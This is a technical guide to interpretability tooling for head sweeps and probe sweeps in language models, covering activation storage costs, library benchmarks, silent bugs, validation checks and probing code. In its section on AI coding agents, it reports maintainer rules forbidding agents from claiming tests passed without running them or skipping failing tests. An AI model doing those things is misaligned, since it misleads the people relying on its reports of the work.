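Short prompts avoid the problem. Yu and colleagues ran Qwen3-0.6B once on a 17-token IOI sentence and recorded the patterns of all 448 heads, which took up about 260 kilobytes. They found a head that attends from a repeated name to its first occurrence (2.2) and one that puts nearly all its attention on the first word (19.4).

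vLLM now has its own way to save activations. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, it can write the hidden states (the residual stream) of selected layers to disk during inference. ProjectDMX, the team behind DMI-Lib, compared the two on a 4-billion-parameter model in *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*. At a batch size of 32, vLLM's feature slowed prompt processing by 41.7% and DMI-Lib by 2.7%, although DMI-Lib was capturing about 13 times as much data. The test left out the cost of writing to disk, and the developers of one contestant ran it.

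### Ways to reduce the cost

#### Keep fewer numbers

The easiest way to reduce storage is to keep only chosen positions, which cuts it by a factor of 512 in the example above. The last position is often enough for IOI, because the model predicts the name there, but someone studying what happens at the second "John" has to keep that position too. Keeping fewer positions also saves time. vLLM Hook's developers found that extracting from the final position alone had much lower latency, which did not grow with the prompt's length.

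Many analyses need only a summary of the activations. Mean ablation, for example, needs each head's average output, which the software can update after every activation $x_n$:

$$\mu_n = \mu_{n-1} + \frac{x_n - \mu_{n-1}}{n}$$

It can then discard $x_n$. Comparing the mean residual stream of two classes of prompts takes two running means per layer. For the 80-layer model, these occupy about 5 MB at 4 bytes per number, regardless of the number of prompts.

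A least-squares probe needs more space because it depends on how every pair of entries varies together. Each layer of the residual stream requires an 8,192 × 8,192 table, which comes to 21 GB for all 80 layers. A head's table is only 128 × 128, so the tables for all 5,120 heads take 336 MB.

The drawback is that the researcher must choose the statistic, the labels and the train-test split before the run. Answering a new question requires running the model again, whereas someone with 671 GB of stored activations could answer it from disk.

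#### Run less of the model

A probe on layer 5 doesn't use the layers above it, so the forward pass can stop there. In nnsight, `tracer.stop()` ends the pass early. According to NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices*, this often makes work on intermediate layers 2 to 5 times faster. The gain depends on how deep the layer is, and there is none for a sweep that includes the last layer.

Patching needs the logits, so each patched run has to continue to the final layer, but it can start at the layer being patched. Changing a head in layer 9 has no effect on layers 0 to 8, so the software can resume from layer 9 if it has kept the clean residual stream entering that layer. Averaged over all layers, this saves almost half of the computation.

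Patches at the last position can save much more computation. Tokens don't attend to later positions, so such a patch leaves every other position unchanged. The software can reuse the keys and values from those positions, as it would when generating text, and recompute only the last token. On a 15-token sentence, this cuts the number of operations per patch by a factor of about 15. Hooks written for a full pass will need adjusting, because the position axis will have only one entry.

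#### Patch many copies at once

Short prompts leave most of a GPU idle, so a sweep can put several patched copies of a prompt in one batch. The loop in the previous section ran GPT-2 small 144 times. The version below runs it 12 times, each time on a batch of 12 copies with a different head patched in each copy. Here `clean_tokens` is the tokenised clean sentence, and the other names are as before.

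```python
copies = clean_tokens.repeat(12, 1)       # copy h gets head h patched
h = torch.arange(12)

for layer in range(12):
    name = f"blocks.{layer}.attn.hook_z"
    def patch(z, hook):                   # [copy, position, head, 64]
        z[h, -1, h] = corrupted[name][0, -1]
        return z
    logits = model.run_with_hooks(copies, fwd_hooks=[(name, patch)])
    grid[layer] = logits[:, -1, mary] - logits[:, -1, john]
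```

Each copy of the input is a separate row of the batch, so the patches do not interfere. Batching does not change the number of operations, and larger batches reduce the time only until the GPU is fully occupied.

Memory is the other limit, and the logits often exhaust it. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so running all 144 copies of a 1,024-token prompt in one batch would produce 30 GB of logits at 4 bytes each. The logit difference uses only the logits at the last position, so code that applies the unembedding matrix only at that position avoids nearly all of this memory use.

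#### Load one layer at a time

The weights of Llama 3.1 70B take up 140 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, far more than a consumer GPU can hold. Ordinary offloading keeps them in main memory or on disk and copies each layer to the GPU when a batch reaches it. If the GPU can process 8 prompts at a time, 1,000 prompts make 125 batches. The software copies 140 GB for each batch, or 17.5 TB in all.

*fpwap*, an open-source library for collecting activations, reverses the order of the loops. It loads the first layer, passes the entire dataset through it, saves the resulting residual stream, then loads the second layer and repeats. It copies each layer to the GPU once, so it transfers 140 GB in total. But it has to store the residual stream of every prompt between layers, which takes 8.4 GB in this example.

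The developer tested the method on one RTX 5090, a consumer GPU with 32 GB of memory. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model processed 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens in about 17 minutes, or 1,221 tokens per second. Llama 3.1 405B took just under 12 minutes to process 256 prompts. Its speed, 45.7 tokens per second, was about a quarter of the developer's target. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the method was 7.25 times as fast as ordinary offloading.

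*fpwap* can compute class means and principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) incrementally. By default it keeps raw activations only for the last token. Its hooks cover the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers, so it cannot sweep over individual heads without modification.

#### Use someone else's GPUs

NDIF, the remote service for running nnsight code, loads its models in advance. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, found that this removed the loading time, which otherwise grew almost in proportion to the model's size. Sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay. For activation patching, NDIF was faster than their own cluster node on models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

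The NNsight and NDIF paper also compares NDIF with Petals, a service that spreads a model across volunteers' machines. The two were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at patching. Petals has to send hidden states to the user's computer for editing and then receive them back, while NDIF edits them on the server and can return only the logit difference.

The amount of data a researcher saves from a remote run also affects how long it takes to download. One test network carried about 60 MB per second. At that speed, the 671 GB of residual streams would take about three hours to download, and the last-token version would take 22 seconds. A grid of 5,120 logit differences would arrive almost immediately.

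### What the published benchmarks measure

The vLLM-Lens speed comparison used OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on one GPU. The task was to generate 1,000 completions of prompts from the Alpaca dataset and collect the residual stream at one layer for every token.

| Compared with | Result for vLLM-Lens |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | 8.1 times faster |
| nnsight's vLLM version, 0.6.3 | 10.6 times faster |
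| TransformerLens | 44.8 times faster |
| vLLM without any extraction | About 20% slower |

They used default settings throughout. For the tools without automatic batching, they started at a batch size of 512 and halved it until the run fitted in memory.

The developers say that they ran every test on the cluster where they had tuned vLLM-Lens, which may favour it, and that they did not test nnsight's remote execution. But they think the benchmark may understate vLLM-Lens's advantage in audits that mix probing, steering and ordinary questioning in one batch.

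The factor of 10.6 for nnsight is out of date. The developers attribute most of the gap to a problem addressed by a then pending nnsight update. In a provisional test of that update, nnsight was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU and 1.9 times slower on four. nnsight has since reached version 0.8.4.

Generating text while reading one layer differs greatly from sweeping over heads. A model generates one token per pass, and much of an inference engine's speed comes from handling that stage well. A head sweep usually has fixed prompts, processes all the tokens of each prompt together and generates nothing. For Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire prepared the text beforehand and had the model only read it, which is much faster per token than generating. Each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten would finish the 3 billion tokens in six hours.

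Lin reports that interp-engine has over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a demonstration with Neuronpedia's Jacobian Lens tool, it finished generating about 7 times faster, with the same outputs. As with the earlier figures, these are the developer's own numbers, and neither comes from a sweep over heads.

In an older but more relevant test, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues in 2024 timed activation patching on a batch of 32 IOI sentences with four libraries. One of these, baukit, is a small set of PyTorch utilities. The table gives the times in seconds.

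| Library | Patching, GPT2-XL | Patching, Llama 3.1 8B | Loading, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 0.073 | 0.352 | 4.5 |
| pyvene | 0.074 | 0.348 | 5.7 |
| TransformerLens | 0.205 | 0.332 | 20.6 |
| nnsight | 0.073 | 0.335 | 6.0 |

They conclude that the libraries patch at comparable speeds and that researchers should choose on features and ease of use. Speeds were comparable on Llama, where TransformerLens was marginally the fastest, but on GPT2-XL it took almost three times as long as the others. It also loaded models more slowly, probably because it converted the weights to its own format, but a sweep loads the model only once. The test predates TransformerLens 3.0, which keeps Hugging Face's model instead of converting the weights.

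TransformerLens was 44.8 times slower than vLLM-Lens at generating text, but about as fast as other Hugging Face-based tools at patching an 8-billion-parameter model. The patching result is more relevant to anyone planning a head sweep.

No published benchmark seems to time patching every head with current versions of these libraries. Yu and colleagues come closest with their timings for reading activations, but DMI-Lib does not patch. The 2024 timings allow a rough estimate. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. At a third of a second per head, patching them all on 32 sentences would take about six minutes on an H100 node, without any of the savings above.

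## Choosing between a packaged library and custom code

Zeroing every head of GPT-2 in turn takes about thirty lines of plain PyTorch, so a package isn't necessary. A package helps mostly when the work extends to another model or experiment. TransformerLens uses the same name for the same point in every architecture it supports, so a GPT-2 script needs few changes to run on Llama. The project also tests its hooks, and many people have used them, whereas only one person has used a new custom hook.

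The main advantage of custom code is control. A researcher who wrote every line knows which tensor the hook changes, can skip layers that the sweep does not need, and can study a model as soon as Hugging Face supports it. Custom code also has fewer hidden defaults. For example, HookedTransformer adds a beginning-of-text token to the prompt for most models, but Hugging Face's GPT-2 tokenizer does not, so a token at position 5 in Hugging Face is at position 6 in HookedTransformer.

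Waiting for a package to support a new model is less of a problem than it was. The TransformerLens project now describes adding an architecture as mostly bookkeeping, in which a contributor points the library at each Hugging Face module and supplies rules for reshaping the weights. Under *AGENTS.md*, the project's instructions for AI coding agents, contributors also need to register the architecture in four places, test that the logits match Hugging Face's, and run the verification suite. Someone who only wants to zero heads can write custom code using the path to one module and the size of a head.

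Custom code is a reasonable choice for one sweep on an unsupported model, and a package is usually worth using in a study that covers several models or methods. With either one, the full set of scores can look plausible and still be wrong.

### Wrong numbers without an error message

#### A reimplementation that differs from the original

HookedTransformer runs its own implementation of each model, and these implementations have sometimes been wrong. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.8.1 corrected the rotary base for the Llama 3.1 models, version 2.9.0 brought several models closer to their behaviour in Hugging Face Transformers, and version 2.15.1 fixed Llama's rotary embeddings again.

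A wrong rotary base is a good example of an error that a short test can miss. Rotary embeddings encode position by rotating pairs of entries in the query and key vectors. For pair $i$ in a head of size $d$, the angle per token is

$$\theta_i = b^{-2i/d}$$

where $b$ is the base. Llama 2 uses a base of 10,000 and Llama 3 uses 500,000. Suppose someone runs Llama 3 with the old base. For the middle pair of a 128-entry head, two tokens that are 10 positions apart get a relative rotation of 0.1 radians instead of 0.014, which may not change much. At 1,000 positions apart, the rotation is 10 radians instead of 1.4, so the attention scores no longer reflect the distance the model learned. The model could still answer a 15-token IOI prompt correctly.

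Small differences between two implementations can also come from harmless rounding. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives typical sizes for the largest logit difference between TransformerBridge and Hugging Face. At 32-bit precision with eager attention, it is usually below 0.00005, and the developers treat 0.0001 or more as suspicious. At bfloat16, a 16-bit format, differences up to 0.01 are normal.

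A recommended way to tell a bug from rounding error is to run both versions at 64-bit precision. This shrinks rounding error by about eight orders of magnitude, but a discrepancy caused by a bug stays the same size.

Mixture-of-experts models are noisier because they send each token to a few of many small networks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which networks process it. For Mixtral at half precision, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports logit errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002. This is far smaller than the mean IOI logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, so rounding alone is seldom a reason to avoid a package, and bugs are a better one.

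Wrapping the original model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the bridge recomputes attention for many models. TransformerLens lists a mismatched rotary base first among the common causes of divergence in new bridge adapters. Other causes are a wrong number of shared key-value sets and a missing cap on attention scores in models that need one, such as Gemma 2.

#### Weights that the library has changed

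HookedTransformer also rewrites a model's weights when it loads them. This doesn't change the model's predictions, but it can change scores calculated directly from the weights. TransformerBridge leaves the weights raw unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, so an old script can run on version 3.0 and give different scores.

The most important change concerns layer normalisation. For a residual stream vector $x$ with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it computes

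$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Let $u$ be the row of the unembedding matrix for "Mary" minus the row for "John". Since the final vector is a sum of component outputs, head $h$ adds

$$s_h = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,(\gamma \odot u)\cdot(o_h - \bar{o}_h)$$

to the logit difference, with $\sigma$ fixed at its value in that run. Here $\bar{o}_h$ is the mean of the entries of $o_h$.

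Folding multiplies $\gamma$ into the unembedding matrix, so a script that reads the folded matrix gets $u' = \gamma \odot u$. HookedTransformer also centres every matrix that writes to the residual stream, which makes $\bar{o}_h$ zero, so the script only has to compute $u' \cdot o_h / \sigma$. On raw weights, the same code computes $u \cdot o_h / \sigma$, which leaves out $\gamma$.

A toy model has a residual stream three entries wide, with $\sigma = 1$, $u = (1, 1, 0)$ and $\gamma = (0.5, 2, 1)$. One head writes $(2, -1, -1)$ and another writes $(-1, 2, -1)$. On raw weights, the script gives both heads a score of 1. Their true scores are $-1$ and $3.5$, so the first head pushes towards the wrong name.

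TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* calls attributions from raw weights wrong and advises turning the mode on for this kind of analysis. Raw weights work equally well if the script includes $\gamma$ and subtracts the mean. The mode changes the weights in place, so you have to reload the model to get the raw ones back, and the developers warn against enabling it twice. It also centres the unembedding matrix, which shifts all logits at a position by the same amount, so individual logits no longer match Hugging Face's, but probabilities and logit differences still do.

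Another of these changes affects ablation. GPT-2 adds a bias $b_V$ to every value vector, and each head's attention weights sum to 1, so

$$z_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\,(W_V\hat{x}_j + b_V) = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\,W_V\hat{x}_j + b_V$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the normalised input. The bias adds the same vector to the stream on every prompt, so the library moves it into the bias of the whole attention layer. Setting $z$ to zero on raw weights removes this constant vector along with the rest of the head's output. On processed weights the constant stays. The same zero-ablation code can therefore produce two different grids for GPT-2. Mean ablation and patching are unaffected, because the replacement value contains the constant whenever the original does. Llama has no such bias.

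#### A layer that returns something new

Keeping Hugging Face's own model does not protect a script from changes in Hugging Face's code. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes one such change. Before version 4.54 of Transformers, a Llama or Qwen layer returned a tuple whose first element was the residual stream. Since then, it has returned the tensor itself. Consider a hook that should zero the stream at the last position:

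```python
def zero_last_position(module, inputs, output):
    output[0][:, -1] = 0
```

In the old version, `output[0]` takes the tensor out of the tuple. That tensor has axes for prompt, position and entry, so zeroing `[:, -1]` clears the whole vector at the last position of every prompt. In the new version, `output[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch. The result has axes for position and entry, so `[:, -1]` selects the last entry at every position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the hook now zeroes only one of 4,096 entries at each position, and only for the first prompt. The code still runs, but the logits barely change, and the researcher might conclude that the layer is unimportant.

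Dumas says the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, but gives no count. nnterp's automatic shape tests caught the change on the first day, and its `layers_output` returns a tensor with or without the change.

Packaged libraries, like custom code, depend on Hugging Face's code. According to the TransformerLens documentation, any minor release of Transformers can break the adapters' mapping of components. Package maintainers run tests after an upgrade, but the owner of an old notebook usually doesn't. Saving the library versions with the results at least makes such errors traceable.

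### What a package saves in code

MURANO, introduced earlier for its reproduction of the IOI heads, is meant to support a whole study, not just access to the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues released it in August 2026 and built it on nnterp and nnsight. An experiment is a list of steps, such as loading prompts, recording activations, scoring heads, intervening and evaluating. The steps share one container of named results, and each declares which results it needs and produces.

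Before running a step, the software checks that the step's inputs exist and have the declared types, but it does not check the type of the output. It warns when two steps in a pipeline would write under the same name. Users can also check a pipeline without running it, but this check assumes an empty container. If a pipeline continues from earlier results, an error may therefore appear only after some steps have run.

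MURANO also gives parts of the model standard addresses. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` means the query of head 3 in layer 5 at the last position. This lets users pass heads selected in one step directly to an ablation or patching step. However, only one operation accepts the query, key or value part of an address.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compare eight tools on seven operations. In the table below, "Extra" means that users must add their own code or a companion package, and "No" means that the researchers found no support in the documentation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features.

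| Tool | Record | Attribute | Patch | Attention | Steer | SAE | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MURANO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TransformerLens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Extra | Extra | Extra |
| nnsight | Yes | Extra | Yes | Extra | Extra | Extra | Extra |
| pyvene | Yes | No | Yes | Extra | Yes | Yes | Extra |
| sae-lens | Yes | Extra | Extra | Extra | Extra | Yes | No |
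| EasyEdit2 | Extra | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| nnterp | Yes | Yes | Yes | Extra | Yes | Extra | Extra |
| Neuronpedia | Yes | Extra | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table seems to underrate at least one library. It gives nnterp only "Extra" for reading and editing attention patterns, but Dumas documents a built-in property that does both on supported models.

Developers also tend to choose comparison columns that suit their own library. In *INTERPRETO*, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) compare libraries on the steps of finding and labelling learned concepts. Their own library gets a tick in all six columns, while nnsight, nnterp and TransformerLens get ticks only for splitting a model and for packaging and documentation. These three tools look far weaker there than in MURANO's table because the two tables compare libraries on different tasks. A researcher planning a head sweep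 can ignore most of both tables and check whether a tool can patch and read attention.

Bayat Makou and colleagues count 17 code statements for the IOI head sweep with MURANO and 35 with nnsight. Intervening along a direction that separates true from false statements takes 10 with MURANO and 14 with nnsight, and an SAE steering experiment takes 13 with MURANO and 24 with sae-lens. The counts exclude imports, shared setup, comments and printing. The researchers warn that the counts do not measure usability or reproducibility, and they did not test how long users take or how many mistakes they make.

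How much code a packaged library saves also depends on the experiment. MURANO's sweep holds all the other heads at their clean values, which probably accounts for some of the extra nnsight code. A sweep that lets later heads respond needs much less code.

### A head sweep in plain PyTorch

The code below zeroes each head of GPT-2 small in turn and records the change in the logit difference. It uses the same hook on the input of `c_proj` as the first example of library access above.

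```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "openai-community/gpt2"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    name, attn_implementation="eager").eval()

text = "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
tokens = tok(text, return_tensors="pt")
mary, john = tok.encode(" Mary")[0], tok.encode(" John")[0]
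n_layers, n_heads = model.config.n_layer, model.config.n_head
size = model.config.n_embd // n_heads           # 64 in GPT-2 small

def zero_head(head):
    def hook(module, inputs):
        z = inputs[0].clone()                   # [batch, position, 768]
        z[..., head*size : (head+1)*size] = 0
        return (z,)
    return hook

@torch.no_grad()
def score():
    logits = model(**tokens).logits[0, -1]
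    return (logits[mary] - logits[john]).item()

clean = score()
grid = torch.zeros(n_layers, n_heads)
for layer in range(n_layers):
    c_proj = model.transformer.h[layer].attn.c_proj
    for head in range(n_heads):
        handle = c_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(zero_head(head))
        try:
            grid[layer, head] = score() - clean
        finally:
            handle.remove()
```

A negative entry means zeroing the head lowered the score. The `finally` block removes the hook even if a run crashes, so an old ablation does not affect the next run in a notebook. The tuple change does not affect the hook, because PyTorch always passes a pre-hook its module's positional inputs as a tuple.

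The code from the definition of `zero_head` onwards has fewer than 20 statements, about the same as MURANO's 17, but it runs a simpler experiment. It uses zeros instead of patches and lets the other heads' outputs change.

Moving the sweep to Llama or Qwen means changing `c_proj` to `model.model.layers[layer].self_attn.o_proj` and using those models' names for the configuration values. The head size is the input width of `o_proj` divided by the number of heads, which can differ from the residual stream's width divided by the number of heads. In Qwen3-0.6B, for example, each of the 16 heads has 128 entries (2,048 / 16), but dividing the residual stream's width gives 64. With a head size of 64, ablating "head 5" would zero the second half of head 2, and the loop would never reach the last eight heads.

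### Checking the sweep

Four quick checks catch most of these mistakes. The unhooked logits should equal the original model's, each row of an attention pattern should sum to 1, an edit should change the output, and the heads' contributions should add up to the layer's output. The following code runs them on layer 9:

```python
attn = model.transformer.h[9].attn
seen = {}
def save(module, inputs, output):
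    seen["z"], seen["out"] = inputs[0], output

handle = attn.c_proj.register_forward_hook(save)
with torch.no_grad():
    A = model(**tokens, output_attentions=True).attentions[9]
handle.remove()

# no leftover hooks, and zeroing a head had an effect
assert abs(score() - clean) < 1e-5
assert grid[9, 9] != 0

# attention rows sum to 1
rows = A.sum(-1)
assert torch.allclose(rows, torch.ones_like(rows), atol=1e-5)

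# contributions plus the bias give the layer's output
W = attn.c_proj.weight                          # [768 in, 768 out]
parts = [seen["z"][..., h*size:(h+1)*size] @ W[h*size:(h+1)*size]
         for h in range(n_heads)]
assert torch.allclose(sum(parts) + attn.c_proj.bias,
                      seen["out"], atol=1e-3)
```

This sweep runs Hugging Face's own model, so the first check is only whether the score returns to its clean value after the hooks are removed. If a library has its own implementation of the model, researchers should compare its full logits with Hugging Face's, preferably on a prompt as long as the ones they plan to study, because a wrong rotary base might not show up on a short prompt.

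If each row of the attention pattern sums to 1, the software captured the weights after the softmax and not the raw scores. In some models, the rows of a correctly captured pattern sum to less than 1. The gpt-oss models, for example, include an extra learned term in the softmax and then discard its share.

A change in the output shows that the hook does something, which rules out mistakes such as editing a copy without returning it. But the hook may still edit the wrong activations. Huang's misplaced hook, which zeroed entries after $W_O$ had mixed the heads, would pass this check.

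Adding up the heads' contributions reveals a wrong head size in Qwen3-0.6B, because the slices would cover only half of $z$. It also reveals a transposed weight matrix. GPT-2 stores `c_proj` with inputs as rows, while Llama stores its output projection with outputs as rows, and using the wrong orientation in GPT-2 raises no error because the matrix is square.

The sum can also miss errors, because any division of $z$ into slices that covers every entry once gives the right total, even if the slices don't line up with the heads. To test the boundaries, the researcher can average one head's value vectors, weighted by its attention pattern, and compare the result with that head's slice of $z$. This also catches Huang's mistake, since a slice taken after $W_O$ won't match.

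Another good test is to run the same sweep with both custom code and a package. On GPT-2, the sweep above and a TransformerBridge version should agree on all 144 scores apart from rounding, if both use the same tokens and compatibility mode is off. Once the scores agree, the researcher can move the custom version to a model the package does not support.

### The checks that packages ship

nnterp tests each model on the user's own machine as it loads. According to nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing*, it checks that it has found and renamed the modules and that layer outputs have the expected shapes. If the user has asked for attention patterns, it also checks that their rows sum to 1 and that editing them changes the output. Dumas adds tests that interventions take effect and that skipping layers preserves causality. The software warns users whose versions of nnsight or Transformers it has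 not been tested with, and they can then run the tests themselves.

nnterp has less need to compare logits with a reference, because it runs Hugging Face's code. Dumas calls the tests sanity checks and says that subtle bugs may remain. For example, a model might change the attention weights again after the point where nnterp reads them, and nnterp cannot rule this out.

TransformerBridge has a more thorough numerical test suite, which the project runs for each model it verifies. The suite, described in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module*, first compares the bridge with the raw Hugging Face model, then with HookedTransformer, with and without weight processing. It also generates text and scores its readability with GPT-2 Medium. A separate tool compares individual components with their Hugging Face equivalents. According to TransformerLens, state-space models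 such as Mamba have their own tests outside the main suite.

People still using HookedTransformer have less protection against new bugs. The TransformerLens project has quarantined that class's acceptance tests, which check whole models end to end, and warns that changes to the class are no longer tested at that level.

Lin reports comparing interp-engine with Hugging Face Transformers and other interpretability engines on more than 50 models. The scripts are public, and Neuronpedia plans to rerun them periodically. Lin says the comparisons exposed several wrong outputs in other engines, but doesn't name the engines or specify the errors. If that is right, established tools were still giving wrong results in 2026, and comparing independent implementations revealed mistakes that the tools' own tests had missed.

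| Software | When the checks run | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| nnterp | Each time a model loads | Shapes, attention sums and the effect of edits |
| TransformerBridge | When the project verifies a model | Hugging Face and HookedTransformer |
| interp-engine | At release, then periodically | Hugging Face and other engines |

A head sweep could use all three test suites, since they check for different problems. nnterp's tests suit a changing software environment because they run with the researcher's installed versions. The other two are better at finding small numerical errors. None of the three descriptions lists a test that a slice of $z$ belongs to the head with the same number, so the boundary check is worth running with any of them.

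### Code written by AI agents

Coding agents now write much of this software. Lin built interp-engine with AI assistance and expects many people to use it through agents. Larson is developing a tool that uses Claude to draft adapters for new architectures, and the TransformerLens repository already has a command that guides Claude Code through adding a model.

There seems to be no published measurement of how often agents place hooks correctly or choose the right weights. The nearest evidence is the rules that maintainers write for agents, which show what the maintainers worry about but not how often it happens. The TransformerLens rules forbid agents from dismissing a numerical difference as rounding without testing it, claiming that tests passed without running them, or skipping a failing test to get a change accepted.

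Outdated examples are a more concrete problem. Smithery's *transformer lens interpretability*, an instruction file for agents using the library, still loads GPT-2 through the deprecated HookedTransformer, which folds the weights. An agent might write a scoring function from that file and then load the model through TransformerBridge, as the current documentation recommends. The function would then leave out $\gamma$ without raising an error.

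An agent can write 18 extra lines with almost no effort, so the number of statements matters less when an agent writes the code. The checks become more important, because an agent that revises its code until it runs without errors gets no signal from a silent mistake. Assertions in the script turn at least some of those mistakes into errors that the agent has to fix.

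## Probing every layer and every head

A probe sweep trains a separate probe on each component's stored activations. A component's score is how well its probe predicts the labels of new prompts. The scores show where a label can be decoded, but not necessarily where the model uses it.

### Two linear probes

Let $x$ be an activation at one token, either a head's $z$ or the residual stream. Let the label $y$ be 1 for a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and 0 for a false one. A linear probe multiplies each entry of $x$ by a weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression turns that sum into a probability:

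$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[y_n \log p_n + (1-y_n)\log(1-p_n)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The last term is the regularisation. It penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents of the training set.

The other common probe needs no optimiser. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, subtract the mean activation of the false statements from that of the true ones:

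$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad p(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is centred by subtracting the overall mean. They call this a mass-mean probe. For test data that resembles the training data, they replace $\theta \cdot x$ with $\theta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations around their class means. This corrects for other features that overlap with the label and amounts to Fisher's 1936 linear discriminant analysis.

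The two probes can find different directions. Suppose activations have two entries and

$$x = t\,(1, 0) + f\,(1, 1)$$

where $t$ is $1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and $f$ is an unrelated feature that is $1$ or $-1$ equally often in both classes. The mean difference is $(2, 0)$, which is exactly the direction of truth. As a classifier it does badly, because $\theta \cdot x = 2(t + f)$ is zero for half of the statements. Logistic regression settles on the direction $(1, -1)$, which recovers $t$ perfectly. But adding $(1, -1)$ to an activation raises $t$ by 2 and also lowers $f$ by 1, so it changes something besides truth.

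Logistic regression is therefore often better for reading a label, and the mean difference for changing it.

### Training thousands of probes together

All the probes can share one activation cache, so the expensive part happens once. Training them one after another in scikit-learn works but is slow for a thousand heads. Least-squares regression with the same penalty, known as ridge regression, has a closed-form solution:

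$$w = (X^{\top}X + \lambda N I)^{-1} X^{\top} y$$

Each row of $X$ is one centred activation, and the labels are now $1$ and $-1$. The code below solves this for every head at once.

```python
def fit_heads(z, y, lam):                # z: [example, head, 128]
    X = z.permute(1, 0, 2)               # [head, example, 128]
    mean = X.mean(1, keepdim=True)
    std = X.std(1, keepdim=True) + 1e-6
    X = (X - mean) / std
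    G = X.transpose(1, 2) @ X            # one 128 x 128 table per head
    G = G + lam * len(y) * torch.eye(G.shape[-1])
    b = y.mean()
    w = torch.linalg.solve(G, X.transpose(1, 2) @ (y - b)[:, None])
    return w, b, mean, std
```

With 1,024 heads and 5,000 examples, this takes about $1.7 \times 10^{11}$ operations, well under a second on a GPU. The tables in `G` do not depend on the labels, so testing a second label, or a hundred random ones, adds little work. Logistic regression has no such formula, but one optimiser can train all the probes at once by minimising the sum of their losses, because each probe's weights affect only its own loss.

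Every component should use the same training, validation and test split. Otherwise one head may score higher than another because its examples were easier. The split should also keep related prompts together. If a dataset has 20 statements about each country, splitting it row by row puts every country in both the training and the test set. A probe can then do well by learning which country names usually appear in true statements. Holding out whole countries, topics or sentence templates prevents this.

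The validation set is for choosing $\lambda$ and the best components, and the test set is for scoring the final choice once. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) follows this procedure in a sweep over every layer and several token positions. Even with this procedure, the best validation score among a thousand probes is partly due to luck.

### Choices that change the map

The token position matters as much as the layer. Marks and Tegmark found by patching that Llama 2 models store information about a whole statement at its last word and the full stop after it. True and false statements separated clearly in the activations at the full stop. At the last word, the largest differences sometimes reflected the word itself, so all statements ending in "China" formed one cluster whether or not they were true.

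Scores for heads and the residual stream are also hard to compare. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, a head's $z$ has 128 entries and the residual stream has 4,096. With fewer than 4,096 examples, a linear probe on the stream can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones, so its test accuracy depends heavily on $\lambda$. A head's full-width output doesn't need its own probe, because $w \cdot (W_O^h z) = (W_O^{h\top} w) \cdot z$ means that a linear probe on $z$ can do anything a linear probe on the output can.

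The scale of a layer's activations affects how strongly the penalty restrains its probe. If one layer's activations are ten times as large as another's, its probe needs weights only a tenth as large, and the penalty is a hundredth as large. The residual stream usually grows with depth, so a fixed $\lambda$ restrains the probes on early layers more, which may explain part of the rise in accuracy across the map. Standardising each entry on the training data, as the code above does, removes most of the effect.

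Chance accuracy depends on class balance. If 70% of the statements are false, a probe that always predicts "false" is 70% accurate. Many researchers instead report AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A useless probe has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the class balance.

A low score from a linear probe doesn't mean the information is absent. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* describes probes that predict, before a model starts its answer, whether the answer will be right. For GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.64 and small neural networks reached 0.76. On other versions of the task, the two kinds of probe scored about the same.

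### Why later layers stay accurate

Probe accuracy on the residual stream often climbs over a few layers and then stays high to the end. The flat part follows from the stream being a running sum, which Ferrando and colleagues write out layer by layer. For a probe direction $w$ and a stream $n$ layers further on,

$$w \cdot x^{\,l+n} = w \cdot x^{\,l} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{l+n} w \cdot \Big(\sum_h o^{\,k,h} + m^{\,k}\Big)$$

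Suppose layer 5 writes $+3$ along $w$ for true statements and $-3$ for false ones, and each of the next six layers adds unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total noise has a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the probe from layer 5 is still right on about 99% of statements at layer 11, even though none of the six later layers used or added information about truth.

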